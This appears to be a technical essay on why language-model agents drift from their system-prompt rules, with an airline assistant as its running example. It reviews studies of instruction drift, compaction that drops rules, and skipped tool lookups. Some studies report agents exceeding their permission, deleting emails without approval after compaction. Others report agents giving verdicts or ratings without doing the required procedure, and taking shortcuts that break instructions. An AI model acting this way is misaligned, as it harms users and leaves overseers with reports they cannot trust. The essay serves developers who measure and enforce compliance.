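A model may also follow its system prompt less as a conversation grows, even if nobody contradicts it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) called this instruction drift in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They gave each of two copies of a chatbot its own system prompt, such as an instruction to reply in French, and had them talk to each other for eight rounds. To test one copy, they went back to each round, replaced the other copy's message with a test question, and scored the answer with code.

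In 200 conversations with another copy of itself, Llama 2 Chat with 70 billion parameters followed its own system prompt less and less as the conversations went on. It also gradually adopted the other copy's instructions, which it could infer only from that copy's messages. Li and colleagues ruled out the other copy's system prompt as the source of the drift by repeating the test without it.

The researchers suspected that attention was responsible. In one attention head of a smaller Llama 2 model, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. By contrast, if attention were spread evenly over the input, the system prompt's share would equal its share of the input's length and would decline smoothly with every new token. For the airline's assistant, it would fall from 98% after the first message to 17% after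 another 60,000 tokens. As the researchers acknowledge, the experiment showed only that attention and compliance declined together, not that one caused the other.

Later work suggests that drift may not keep growing. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) followed three open models for up to ten turns. At each turn, they measured how much the model's next-token probabilities differed from those of GPT-4.1, given the same conversation. The difference fluctuated around a stable level for each model, and reminders of the goal lowered it. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) similarly reports that under pressure, adherence levelled off after the second turn.

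A model's behaviour could level off at a point where it still breaks a rule in every reply. Ten turns is also a short run for an agent. Dongre and colleagues supported their account by showing that the difference from GPT-4.1 tended to fall when it was high. This is weak evidence over so few turns, because any noisy measurement tends to fall after an unusually high value.

### How a model's own replies become examples

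A conversation also contains the model's earlier replies, which can act as examples of how to respond. Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do* with four open models from the Gemma and Llama families. They put a rule such as "Respond in bullet points" in the first user message, filled the conversation with up to 50 turns of unrelated material, and checked the model's final reply. They edited the model's earlier replies so that all of them followed the rule in some versions and broke it in others.

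Compliance generally fell as the conversation grew. It was much higher after a history of compliance than after a history of violations, and this difference was larger in longer conversations. Even the 50-turn versions averaged fewer than 5,000 tokens, so models can stop following a rule while a conversation is still short by an agent's standards.

If the airline's assistant skips one record lookup, the conversation then contains an example of a reply without a lookup, which makes the next omission more likely. This could also have contributed to the decline that McMillan found within coding sessions.

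### Prohibitions and requirements

In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) argues that long conversations weaken prohibitions but not requirements. Gamage had 12 models investigate a simulated server fault. At the second turn, the models read a policy file with three things to include in every response and five to avoid. At some point between turns 5 and 25, Gamage asked for a detailed incident report and checked it against all eight rules. Gamage recorded compliance with individual rules for only four of the models, and the table compares two of those rules.

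| Model | No bullet points: turn 5 | Turn 25 | Include the incident number: turn 5 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 60% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron 120B | 77% | 63% | 37% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The contrast is striking for Mistral and Qwen, but Gamage's general conclusion goes too far. Compliance with the bans on headings, the first person and the word "however" never fell below 87% in any of the four models. Most of the decline came from the ban on bullet points and, in Mistral's case, the ban on code blocks. Qwen also broke one of the requirements, to end every response with a fixed tag, more than half the time at every depth. So the particular rule mattered at least as much as whether it was a prohibition.

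Gamage considers the possibility that requirements last longer than prohibitions because each response that follows a requirement gives the model an example to copy, whereas avoiding a bullet point leaves no visible example. The experiment couldn't separate this explanation from weakening attention. If this explanation is right, the airline's assistant should be fairly likely to keep looking up records once it has done so several times, because the calls stay in the history. Following a rule against promising refunds would leave no such examples.

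The experiment also separated the effect of input length from the effect of content. Adding 20 definitions of cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in total, increased the share of reports that broke at least one rule by 13 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7 for Llama 3.3 70B. Adding definitions that were at least as long but had no cloud-computing content produced 38% of that increase in Gemini and none in Llama.

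In those two models, the topic of the extra text therefore mattered more than its length. Gamage attributes the failures to text that pushes the policy out of the model's effective attention range. But chat formats usually put tool definitions before the conversation. If they were placed there in this case, they lengthened the input without adding any text between the policy file and the report.

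The policy file was a tool result early in the conversation, not part of the system prompt. The instruction hierarchy ranks tool results lowest, so a model trained to follow it might follow system prompt rules for longer.

### An audit of real conversations

*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh et al., 2027) examined how well a deployed agent followed its system prompt. The agent, based on GPT-4o, had guided 185 people through four sessions of career reflection in a randomized trial. The researchers analysed all 17,930 turns. They labelled most of them with two other language models, which they had checked against human coders.

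In the larger of the trial's two studies, the system prompt limited replies to one or two sentences. Early in a session, 82% of replies kept to the limit, but past the fifteenth turn only 62% did. Distance from the system prompt may not be the reason for the drop, because compliance was lowest in an activity that required three concrete steps with four details each, which is hard to discuss in two sentences.

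The conversations were also short. At the average message length, 15 exchanges total only about 1,000 words, a tiny part of GPT-4o's context window. The agent still followed its script for ending a session 98% of the time, even though that rule applies only at the end. The script was a fixed text for a recognizable moment, while the length limit applied to every reply and competed with the task. These differences between the rules may explain more than the number of turns does.

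The agent failed to follow some rules from the start. The system prompt told it to ask gently challenging questions, but it challenged participants in only 1.2% of its replies, compared with 1.1% in the other study, whose prompt didn't ask for this. It also praised participants in 52% of replies, despite an instruction not to validate everything automatically. A developer who first noticed these failures late in a session could wrongly conclude that the agent had followed the rules at first and later stopped.

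Compliance often falls during a session, but none of these studies shows that distance from the system prompt is the cause. It may fall because of harder tasks, the model's own earlier violations or the content of later text. To separate these causes, a developer could use conversations as long as the agent's real ones and, as Robinette and colleagues did, vary the history while keeping the final request the same.

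### What compaction removes

*Long-running AI agents quietly drop compliance rules* (Anand, 2026), an opinion column, describes a common fear that by the third day of an agent's run, the rules in its system prompt are "pushed right out of active memory." The column gives no data, and experiments on compaction suggest the opposite. The system prompt is usually the safest place for a rule, while rules given during the conversation often disappear.

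Most agent programs start compacting the conversation when the input fills about 90 to 95% of the context window, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). The program typically asks the model to summarize the work so far, then begins a new input with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. It copies the system prompt word for word, but a rule from the conversation survives only if the summary includes it.

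In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested this difference by giving three models the same company policies in different places. One policy banned emails to anyone outside the company. After compaction, Chen asked the models to do something the policy prohibited.

| Where the policy was | Increase in violations after compaction |
|---|---|
| System message | 0 points |
| Tool output | 33 points |
| Memory entry | 45 points |
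| Standing instruction from the user | 50 points |

The zero for the system message is expected because the program preserved that message in full. Compaction can therefore leave the rules in a system prompt intact, but a model might still skip them for other reasons.

In Chen's main experiment, all the policies were outside the system message. Seven models never broke them before compaction but broke them 30% of the time afterwards. They broke a policy in 38% of cases when the summary dropped it, and never when the summary kept it. Violations rose most for rules specific to one company, by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for general safety norms that models often follow without instructions. A rule about which complaints go to a human is specific to the airline, so the assistant would be unlikely to follow it by default.

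Repeated compaction makes the losses worse because each summary builds on the previous one. Salle and colleagues studied coding agents whose first user message contained three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet access. On average, the first summary left out about one rule and the tenth about two, although the program explicitly instructed the models to keep constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.7 of the three rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.5.

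How much a summary loses also depends on the kind of instruction. In 44 real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries kept 81% of the users' constraints. They lost 6% of requirements about what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The agent's files show what it has built, but they may not record a request to ask before changing something.

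Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, report a much lower survival rate of 17% for constraints that users gave in conversation. They mostly tested smaller open models and placed each constraint at the start of about 100,000 tokens of other, often unrelated material. In one of their datasets, the rate was around 90% for conversations of only 10,000 tokens. The 81% figure is therefore a better guide to current coding agents, while the 17% figure is more relevant to smaller models that summarize very long histories.

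Wang and colleagues also tested what an agent does after losing such a constraint. A user asked the agent to suggest emails to delete, but not to delete any until told to. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but after compaction it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. In 28 of those, the constraint was missing from the summary.

The airline's three late rules should survive compaction as well as the first line of the system prompt does. Instructions that reach the model by other routes are at greater risk, such as Claude Code's CLAUDE.md file or the new permissions that Codex sends partway through a session. Developers of similar agents should check that the program restores these instructions after compaction.

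A summary can also undermine a rule that is still in the system prompt. In one of the inbox sessions, the summary turned a request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional emails. If a summary included the fact that the airline's assistant had already looked up the customer's record, the assistant might skip the next lookup, even though the rule requires one before every reply. The summary would then act as a later message that conflicts with the system prompt, and many of the models that Laddha and colleagues tested usually followed the later message.

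## Skipped ratings, tool calls and routing steps

The model can fail to follow the airline's record lookup, routing rule and rating protocol for reasons unrelated to their position in the prompt. The record lookup is the easiest to study because a tool call either appears in the log or doesn't.

### Lookups that agents skip

*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) turned six procedural manuals into 285 tasks for agents. The manuals included airline, retail and telecom customer-service policies, a purchasing procedure and a cabin safety guide. For each task, GPT-5.4 wrote a scenario, a list of checks, such as "look up the stock before assigning a warehouse worker", and a separate formal description of what the manual allowed. A logic solver then searched for sequences of up to 16 tool calls that passed the checks but violated the formal description, or that fit the description but failed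 the checks. The researchers kept only tasks on which the checks and the description agreed.

Six small or mid-sized models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted every task five times with the manual in their input. A program compared their tool calls with the checks and found 10,895 failures.

| What went wrong | Failed checks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never made a required call with the right details | 6,349 | 58% |
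| The agent never made a call that an ordering rule refers to | 2,006 | 18% |
| The agent made a forbidden call | 2,184 | 20% |
| The agent made the calls in the wrong order | 250 | 2% |
| The agent did none of several acceptable things | 105 | 1% |

Missing calls account for just over three-quarters of the failures, and calls in the wrong order for 2%. The agents tended to act without looking up information first. The calls they missed most often were mostly lookups, such as item details in the retail tasks (615 failures), stock levels in purchasing (449) and flight status in the airline tasks (306).

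In one retail task, a customer wanted to swap an item on an existing order. Qwen3.6, with 36 billion parameters, made six lookups in each of its five attempts, found that the order could no longer be changed, and didn't try to change it. Two models with about 8 billion parameters looked up the order only once in each of their five attempts, then tried to change it.

Anand and colleagues conclude that their tasks mainly measure whether agents call the right tools at all. That's a little too strong, because a call with the wrong details, such as a lookup of the wrong order, also counts as missing. Still, missing calls made up about half to two-thirds of the failures in every domain, including those where most tools take only one argument, so wrong details are unlikely to explain all the missing calls.

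One omission can also fail several checks. In a task about an unruly passenger, an agent that doesn't notify the captain fails the check for that call and two more about what must come after it. The percentages therefore describe failed checks, which outnumber the calls that agents left out.

The researchers also counted how often an agent changed something before looking anything up. In the airline tasks, Qwen3.6 did this in 0% of attempts, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 4.5%, and the smaller Qwen3 and the 21-billion-parameter gpt-oss in about 30%. All of them had the same manual with the rules in the same places. A difference in training seems a simpler explanation than a difference in how strongly position affects each model, though both may contribute. The researchers suggest that Qwen3.6 learned to look before acting.

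This measure misses some important failures. In the retail tasks, most models almost never acted before their first lookup, but they still made too few lookups. Qwen3.6 averaged 4.1 lookups per successful attempt in these tasks, while the other models averaged between 1.8 and 2.6.

### Long manuals and long tool lists

The models generally had more trouble with the customer-service policies, which have between 1,158 and 3,715 words and no more than 16 tools, than with the longest manual, the cabin safety guide, which has 16,644 words and 148 tools. This suggests that agents didn't skip calls mainly because the instructions were deep in a long text. Anand and colleagues attribute the difference to the customer-service tools, which take more arguments and are harder to use correctly. The tasks differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't show that length is harmless.

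Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a reply without calling any tool in 21% of its failures on the cabin safety tasks. The researchers suspect that the unusually long manual triggered this, but they didn't test a shorter one. No other model did anything comparable.

*SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026) also compares long and short procedures. The benchmark has more than 2,000 tasks based on standard operating procedures, the step-by-step instructions that companies write for routine work. The table gives the average success rate across models for eight of the procedures.

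| Procedure | Length (tokens) | Tools | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral abuse, easy version | 1,502 | 3 | 94% |
| Email intent | 766 | 4 | 89% |
| Patient intake | 753 | 6 | 88% |
| Referral abuse, hard version | 2,576 | 6 | 84% |
| Warehouse inspection | 653 | 12 | 44% |
| Content flagging | 850 | 4 | 38% |
| Aircraft inspection | 834 | 7 | 33% |
| Video annotation | 4,492 | 26 | 28% |

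Length alone does not explain the scores in the table. The longest procedure has the lowest score, but aircraft inspection is less than a fifth as long and scored almost as low. The hard version of referral abuse is the second longest, with 28 steps and 12 decision points, and scored well.

Nandi and colleagues acknowledge that the procedures differ in too many ways, including the number of tools, to isolate the effect of length. Removing the 20 distractors among the 26 video annotation tools raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate from 21% to 37%. The shortest procedure is also misleading because, as Schabert and Peters (2026) found in *One Step at a Time*, a bug in its barcode tool leads an agent that follows the procedure faithfully to the wrong answer in 41% of cases.

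*SOPBench* (2025), a separate benchmark with a similar name, supports the same conclusion about tools. It compared models given the full list of tools with models given an "oracle" list of only the tools the task required. With the shorter list, the overall pass rate rose from 69% to 79% for GPT-4o, from 49% to 73% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 32% to 67% for Qwen2.5 72B.

These gains probably overstate the harm of a long tool list, because a list containing only the necessary tools also reveals which lookups to make. Developers can't supply such a list in advance, since they don't know which tools each request will need. But if an assistant skips the record lookup, its developer could at least remove tools the assistant never needs before concluding that the rule is in the wrong place.

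### Transfers that come too early or not at all

The assistant can break the airline's routing rule by transferring customers who haven't threatened legal action or by answering those who have.

Anand and colleagues found that, across the airline, retail and telecom tasks, the forbidden call agents made most often was a transfer to a human, with 224 failed checks. Under the policies, the agents should have handled these requests themselves.

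An agent may transfer too early because it missed the restriction on transfers, which could be easier to miss near the end of a long policy. But it may also do so because a transfer takes one call and ends the task, whereas changing a booking may take several lookups and a call with many arguments. The second explanation would fit the finding that the customer-service tools were the hardest to use.

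Developers more often complain of the opposite failure, in which an agent that should only pass requests to specialists answers them itself. The published counts in *MANTRA* don't show how often that happened. A likely reason for this failure is that the request looks easy to answer. Training generally rewards models for helping the user, and a handoff can look less helpful than an answer, especially when the agent already has the relevant information.

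The rule's condition may also be unclear. "I'll be speaking to my lawyer" is presumably a legal threat, but "my brother-in-law is a lawyer and he was appalled" may not be. If the assistant misjudges such messages, moving the rule to the top of the prompt won't help. The transfer tool's description can also conflict with the rule. If it says to transfer "complex issues", the model has two different routing rules in its input.

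A developer can check the condition by giving the model only the routing rule and a set of customer messages, and asking which messages meet it. If the model sorts them badly, the developer should rewrite the rule before trying to move it.

### Ratings without the work behind them

A skipped lookup leaves a gap in the log, but an agent may still produce a rating after skipping the rating protocol. If the airline's assistant writes "severity 3, cost 2, urgency 4", a program can check the format but not whether the assistant compared the complaint with the criteria or just wrote three plausible numbers.

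Schabert and Peters measured a similar problem in four models using a procedure for verifying businesses. Depending on the model, 31% to 49% of correct verdicts came from runs in which the model hadn't carried out the verification. For Kimi K2.5, the strongest of the four, the figure was 48%. The models presumably inferred the verdict from the details of the case. Anyone who checked only the answers would have counted these runs as successes.

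Vague wording makes this easier. In the *SOP-Bench* procedure for classifying dangerous goods, an instruction to "calculate" the safety data sheet score leaves the model free to estimate it, whereas an instruction to call a named tool does not. Schabert and Peters rewrote the procedures to name the tool and its inputs at each step, state the thresholds for decisions and say what to do in unusual cases. They also marked requirements with words such as MUST. DeepSeek V3.2's success rate across 12 procedures rose from 61% to 83%, even though the whole procedure stayed in the system prompt.

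The capital letters did not cause the improvement, since adding words like MUST without the other details made almost no difference in early tests. After the rewriting, the share of correct answers that DeepSeek reached without following the procedure also rose from 0.3% to 5.1%, because the spelled-out thresholds let the model work out the answer more often without calling the tools.

Ratings can fail even when the instructions are short. The content-flagging procedure in *SOP-Bench* combines scores for the likelihood that a user is a bot, the user's trustworthiness and the severity of the content to choose an action. The procedure has only 850 tokens and four tools, but models got it right just 38% of the time on average. *SOP-Bench* didn't vary the position of the scoring steps, so it doesn't show whether placing them late would make the results worse. Still, developers shouldn't assume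 that a bad rating must be due to a late position.

The order of the steps can affect the scores as well as the format. If the protocol requires an explanation before each score and the assistant gives the score first, the score can't depend on that explanation, which may only justify a number already chosen. A reasoning model may have considered the criteria before starting its visible answer, which would reduce this problem.

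Sometimes the assistant has nowhere to put the rating. The airline's protocol requires it to grade every complaint, but its replies go to customers, who shouldn't see an internal severity score. A model could reasonably leave the score out, and to the developer that looks like a skipped rule. A tool for recording ratings would solve this by letting the model log each score without showing it to the customer.

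### The same instruction in four places

*The Compliance Gap* tested the placement of a procedural instruction but did not compare early with late positions. In the study, Shin asked models to check 50 files by opening each one individually, though they also had a tool that could process the files in a single batch. Shin measured the share of files that the models opened individually.

In 192 sessions, Shin either put the instruction in the system prompt, the user's message or a tool description, or repeated it. Compliance ranged from 26% when the instruction was in the tool description to 65% when it was repeated. The instruction's placement explained 8.9% of the variation in compliance, while its content explained 35.8%.

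The 26% is a useful warning for developers who put rules about a tool in that tool's description, where they may seem to belong. It is weak evidence about late instructions, because the four conditions don't compare the top of a system prompt with the bottom. They differ in the kind of message that carries the instruction and, in one case, in the number of copies.

The fourfold ratio also depends on which wordings of the instruction one compares. The next table shows the share of files that each model opened individually under four wordings. Each figure is an average over ten sessions.

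| Model | "Do NOT batch read" | "Deadline tomorrow" | "As a senior auditor" | "Check these files" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 70% | 60% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 90% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 48% | 62% | 0% |

The paper's main result is the column of zeros, which Shin presents as universal non-compliance. But "check these files" doesn't by itself rule out checking them in a batch, so it's hard to treat the zeros as disobedience. The zeros also widen the spread between wordings, which increases the share of variation that content explains.

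In the other columns, an explicit ban on batch reading worked for four models but had no effect on GPT-4o. Mentioning a deadline led Claude to open every file, although one might expect a deadline to encourage shortcuts. Wording clearly matters a great deal, but the results don't support a simple rule that more explicit instructions work better.

#### Which procedures models followed

Compliance varied just as widely between tasks. The models complied 97% of the time when they had to record a reason for each decision, but 4% of the time when they had to scan files for personal data and mask it before analysing the files. The masking task had no batch tool, so a tempting shortcut like that can't explain the failure.

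Shin attributes the difference to training. People who rate a model's answers can see and reward a written reason, but can't see whether the model masked the data first. This is plausible, though the experiment didn't test it. Writing a reason next to a decision is also simpler than completing three stages in order, and rules about order were among the quickest to fail in Vasileva's tests.

The paper also offers a proof that a gap between what models say and what they do is inevitable if training rewards only text. The proof shows that two models can earn the same reward while behaving differently, but it assumes that training favours the one that takes the shortcut. That may often be true, but it's what the proof needed to show. Developers now also train agents on whether their actions succeed, not only on their text.

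Nine people read the text of some sessions without the tool logs and tried to identify the ones in which the model had followed the procedure. By majority vote, they recognized none of the 15 compliant sessions. If the airline's assistant writes "I've checked your record", the developer should look for the call in the tool log.

Removing the batch tool raised average compliance in three models from 0% to 75%, a bigger difference than Shin found between any two placements. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o mini then opened every file individually, but Llama 3.3 70B opened only 24% of them. A single correction partway through the session produced full compliance in all 30 sessions with the default wording.

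These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. But as the experiment with the batch tool illustrates, an agent can't take a shortcut that the surrounding program doesn't offer, whatever model it uses.

### Releasing one step at a time

A program can also control which instructions the model receives and when. Schabert and Peters compared two ways of delivering the same procedures from *SOP-Bench*. In one, the system prompt contained the whole procedure. In the other, a server sent one step at a time and waited for the model to report the result before sending the next. They ran 15,475 trials with four open-weight models, from the small Ministral 3 8B to Kimi K2.5.

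| Measure | Whole procedure in the system prompt | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Called at least half the expected tools, range across the four models | 76–95% | 95–99% |
| Called every expected tool, GLM 5 | 87% | 84% |
| Called every expected tool, Kimi K2.5 | 89% | 83% |
| Gave a correct answer without following the procedure, range across the four models | 2.1–4.5% | 0.2–0.3% |

This is indirect evidence about position. When steps arrive one at a time, each comes alone, just before the model has to act on it, so none is late in a long prompt. If position or the number of instructions were the main reason models skipped steps, delivering them separately should have fixed most of the problem.

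The share of Ministral's runs that included at least half the expected tools rose from 76% to 95%, so a late position in the prompt may be why it had missed some calls. Position probably wasn't why GLM 5 and Kimi K2.5 missed calls, since the share of their runs that included *every* expected tool fell slightly. It could matter more in the airline's 12,000-token prompt, which was much longer than these procedures.

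The fall might also come partly from how the researchers counted. For two procedures with many branches, they defined the expected tools as those that most successful runs had used when the procedure was in the system prompt. A run that received the steps one at a time and took a different but valid route would then seem to have missed some of the expected tools.

Another bias favours releasing steps separately. Before the main experiment, Schabert and Peters used records from the step-by-step version to find and correct errors in the procedures. They did not do the same with runs that used the full prompt.

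Controlling the steps lowered the stronger models' accuracy by 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points. A model that receives one step at a time can't look ahead to see why a detail will matter or use a later step to notice an earlier mistake. Accuracy fell most on procedures with branches that required looking ahead. Ministral, however, gave 6.5 points more correct answers from runs that had followed the procedure. It apparently had more trouble keeping track of a whole procedure than working without an overview.

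The server also relied on the model's report that a step was complete, so a model could skip a tool call, submit a report and receive the next instruction. A developer could fix this by making the server check the log for the call before sending the next instruction.

### Making the program enforce the rule

The simplest way to guarantee the airline's record lookup is to have the program do it instead of leaving it to the model. When a customer writes, the program can look up the record and add it to the input before the model runs, so the system prompt no longer needs the rule. This works because the airline wants the lookup every time and the program can find the customer number in the login details.

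When a call needs details that only the model can supply, such as a booking reference the customer gives in the middle of a sentence, the developer can use forced tool choice instead. Many model providers offer this setting, which requires the model's next output to be a tool call, either to any tool or to a named one. The program would force the lookup after each customer message and then switch the setting off, because otherwise the model would keep calling the tool and never reply.

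Forcing a model to call a tool doesn't ensure that the call makes sense. If the customer hasn't given a booking reference, a model that must call the lookup tool may invent one. The program should therefore give the model an alternative, such as a tool for asking the customer for the missing detail. It should also count a lookup as done only if it returned the right record, since in *MANTRA* a call with the wrong details counted as a failure, just as a missing call did.

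A form can do something similar for the rating protocol. The developer defines a recording tool that requires whole-number scores from 1 to 5 for severity, cost and urgency, in that order, and the program rejects any call that doesn't match. A field for a short explanation before each score would help the model consider the criteria first. The form prevents missing or out-of-range scores, but the model can still guess.

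#### Blocking an action until its conditions are met

For actions such as refunds and transfers, a program can enforce the required conditions even when the model skips the instruction. The program logs the session and allows a refund call only if the log contains the required lookup. Otherwise, it returns an error that names the missing step.

The condition has to be exact. Anand and colleagues express the rule that a warehouse assignment must follow a stock check as a requirement that at least one stock check comes before at least one assignment. That's reasonable for a short task with one assignment. For the airline, where the rule applies to every reply, a similar condition would accept a 20-reply session with a single lookup at the start. If $m(j)$ is the position in the log of the latest customer message before reply $j$, the airline needs

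$$\text{reply at } j \;\Rightarrow\; \text{there is a lookup at some } i \text{ with } m(j) < i < j$$

The assistant must look up the record after the customer's latest message and before replying. For example, if the customer writes at step 40 and the assistant looks up the record at step 41, it may reply at step 42. If the customer writes again at step 43, the assistant must repeat the lookup before its next reply.

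Translating a whole manual into such conditions is laborious and easy to get wrong. Anand and colleagues generated 703 test cases and kept 285 after automatic validation and a manual review. They discarded any case still unresolved after five rounds of repair, so many of the rejected cases weren't necessarily wrong. The manual review caught some errors that automatic validation had missed. One check accepted only cookies as a treatment for a patient who needed glucose, although another part of the manual listed several suitable foods. Others required the delivery address to match exactly, so "UK" instead of "United Kingdom" would count as a failure.

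A mistake like that loses a model one point in a benchmark, but in a live system it would block a legitimate request. The agent might then retry repeatedly, or give up and transfer the customer. The developer should therefore limit the number of attempts and decide what happens when they run out. It also makes sense to write conditions only for the few actions that would do real damage, such as refunds, and rely on the prompt for the rest.

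#### Routing before the agent runs

A program can route requests with a separate classifier, which sorts each message before the main agent receives it. If the classifier sends legal threats elsewhere, the agent never sees them and can't answer them by mistake. The classifier can be a small language model whose prompt contains only the routing rule, without the thousands of tokens of other instructions in the main agent's prompt.

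The drawback is that legal threats are rare, so many of the transfers would be false alarms. Suppose 1 in 100 messages contains a legal threat, and the classifier catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 2% of the other messages. Out of 10,000 messages, it would correctly transfer 95 customers and wrongly transfer 198. About two-thirds of the transfers would be unnecessary, so the program would make the same error that agents made in *MANTRA*.

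Whether that's acceptable depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. An airline might accept having its staff read 198 ordinary complaints to avoid mishandling 95 legal threats, but it would still miss five others. The classifier could also flag messages without transferring them, and the program could add the routing rule to the input only for those customers. The main agent would then make the final decision, with the rule next to the message it applies to.

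## Shortening and splitting the prompt

Adding the routing rule only for customers who seem to need it also shortens the prompt for everyone else. The airline's assistant then has fewer rules to follow at once, and fewer that might contradict each other. A shorter prompt also puts less text before the late rules, but they stay near the end. If the developer cuts 8,000 tokens from the top of the 12,000-token prompt, the three late rules move from 93–98% of the way through the first input to 81–95%, and their distance from the point where the model starts writing doesn't change.

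Each way of shortening a prompt carries its own risk.

| Method | What changes | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting rules | The rule is gone for every request | Correct behaviour in a rare case that the rule covered |
| Merging duplicates | One copy of a repeated rule remains | Reinforcement, or small differences between the copies |
| Rewriting more briefly | The same rule takes fewer words | Thresholds, exceptions and tool names |
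| Automatic compression | A program drops words that it rates as unimportant | A "not" or an "only" that carries the meaning |
| Loading on demand | The prompt keeps a short description of each set of rules | The whole set, if the model never loads it |
| Dividing work among agents | Each agent has its own shorter prompt | Information that one agent fails to pass to the next |

Shortening procedures can easily backfire. Schabert and Peters got better results by spelling out tools, inputs and thresholds, the same details a developer might trim. Automatic compressors such as LLMLingua, which uses a small language model to find words that can be cut, seem better suited to long documents than to rules.

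### Cutting 80% of a prompt

Upsun's *Prompts are the new legacy code* describes how the cloud-hosting company cut about 80% of its code-review agent's system prompt. It also removed the agent's four sub-agents, separate model sessions that each reviewed the same code for a different kind of fault. On Claude Opus 5, quality held steady, cost per review more than halved, and reviews came back about 25% faster.

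Upsun measured quality on 25 hand-written test cases, scored the same way each time. The cost of running the set fell from about $20 to $7. At first, the shorter prompt failed some cases that the old one had passed. The team judged five of these failures to be false alarms and dropped those cases, because the old prompt had passed them only thanks to a phrase that happened to match them.

Dropping those cases was reasonable, since months of small fixes had fitted the old prompt to the tests. But doing so after seeing the results also makes it easier to conclude that nothing changed. The set also has only 25 cases, so if the shorter prompt failed one extra case in 20, there would still be a 28% chance of seeing no extra failures.

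Upsun also made two changes at once, replacing the prompt and removing its four sub-agents. The sub-agents had all read the same code changes and surrounding files, so removing them would have saved money even with the old prompt.

The team got the idea from Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. It moved some of that text elsewhere, for example by turning the instructions for code review and verification into skills, which the agent loads when it needs them.

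One of the deleted rules told Claude not to write comments in code by default. Its replacement asks for code that resembles the surrounding code, including in the number of comments. The model can judge how many to write because it can see that code. It has nothing similar from which to infer the airline's rating protocol, so it couldn't work out the protocol if the prompt left it out.

Neither company reports how often its agent followed the rules that remained. Coding evaluations mostly check whether the code works, and Harada and colleagues found that models' code could keep passing its tests while breaking formatting rules.

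### Removing contradictions

Deleting a rule can improve compliance when that rule conflicts with another. Breunig calls such a conflict within the input "context clash". When Anthropic's staff read records of their own sessions, they found single requests with instructions both to leave documentation as appropriate and not to add comments. Claude could generally infer what the user wanted, but doing so took more reasoning.

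Upsun had a worse case with another agent, which looks for performance problems. It found a problem but didn't report it, because of a narrow rule that someone had added for an unrelated case and never removed. A developer could easily mistake this for a skipped instruction to report problems.

*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) describes a reasoning method that stopped working inside a longer prompt. In this method, called STAR, the model sets out the situation, task, action and result. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there.

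With STAR in a 10-line prompt, the model answered correctly in all 20 runs and in 100 more that Jo ran as a check. Jo then tested STAR inside an interview-coaching product's prompt, which had grown to more than 60 lines. The model answered correctly in none of 20 runs with one user profile and in six of 20 with another.

Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which may push the model to answer before it reasons. In a separate manual test, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", went through the STAR steps, and then concluded that the user had to drive.

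The experiment doesn't show that length was the cause. The longer prompt also included instructions to act as a job candidate and to keep most answers to 30–60 words, a limit that left little room for four steps of reasoning. Both user profiles came with the same standing instructions, yet the results differed, so the prompt's content mattered as well as its size. Jo didn't test the long prompt with only the conflicting lines removed. If that had restored the correct answers, the developer could have kept most of the other 50 lines.

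### Context files that raise costs

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), a study from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar.ai, tested whether standing instructions help coding agents. The researchers gave four agents real programming tasks, 300 from popular projects and 138 from 12 lesser-known ones, with and without a context file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md.

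| Who wrote the file | Projects | Change in task success | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model | Popular | −0.5 points | +20% |
| A language model | Lesser-known | −2 points | +23% |
| The project's developers | Lesser-known | +2.4 points | About +19% |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant. McMillan says the study found that context files tend to reduce task success, but the study's current version doesn't support that.

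Costs rose because the agents followed the instructions in the files. They used the package manager uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files. Removing the sections on testing from model-written files lowered GPT-5.2's costs by 21% on the lesser-known projects and 16% on the popular ones, with no significant change in success.

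A shorter prompt can therefore save money because the agent does less. Deleting the record lookup would also save the airline money, but the airline wants the lookup to happen.

Deleting instructions can also waste effort. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) compared no context file, a file always in the input, and files the agent could open when needed. One project's file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.7 times per session without the file and 2.4 times with it, and sessions with the file were 23% shorter, though these results come from only five tasks.

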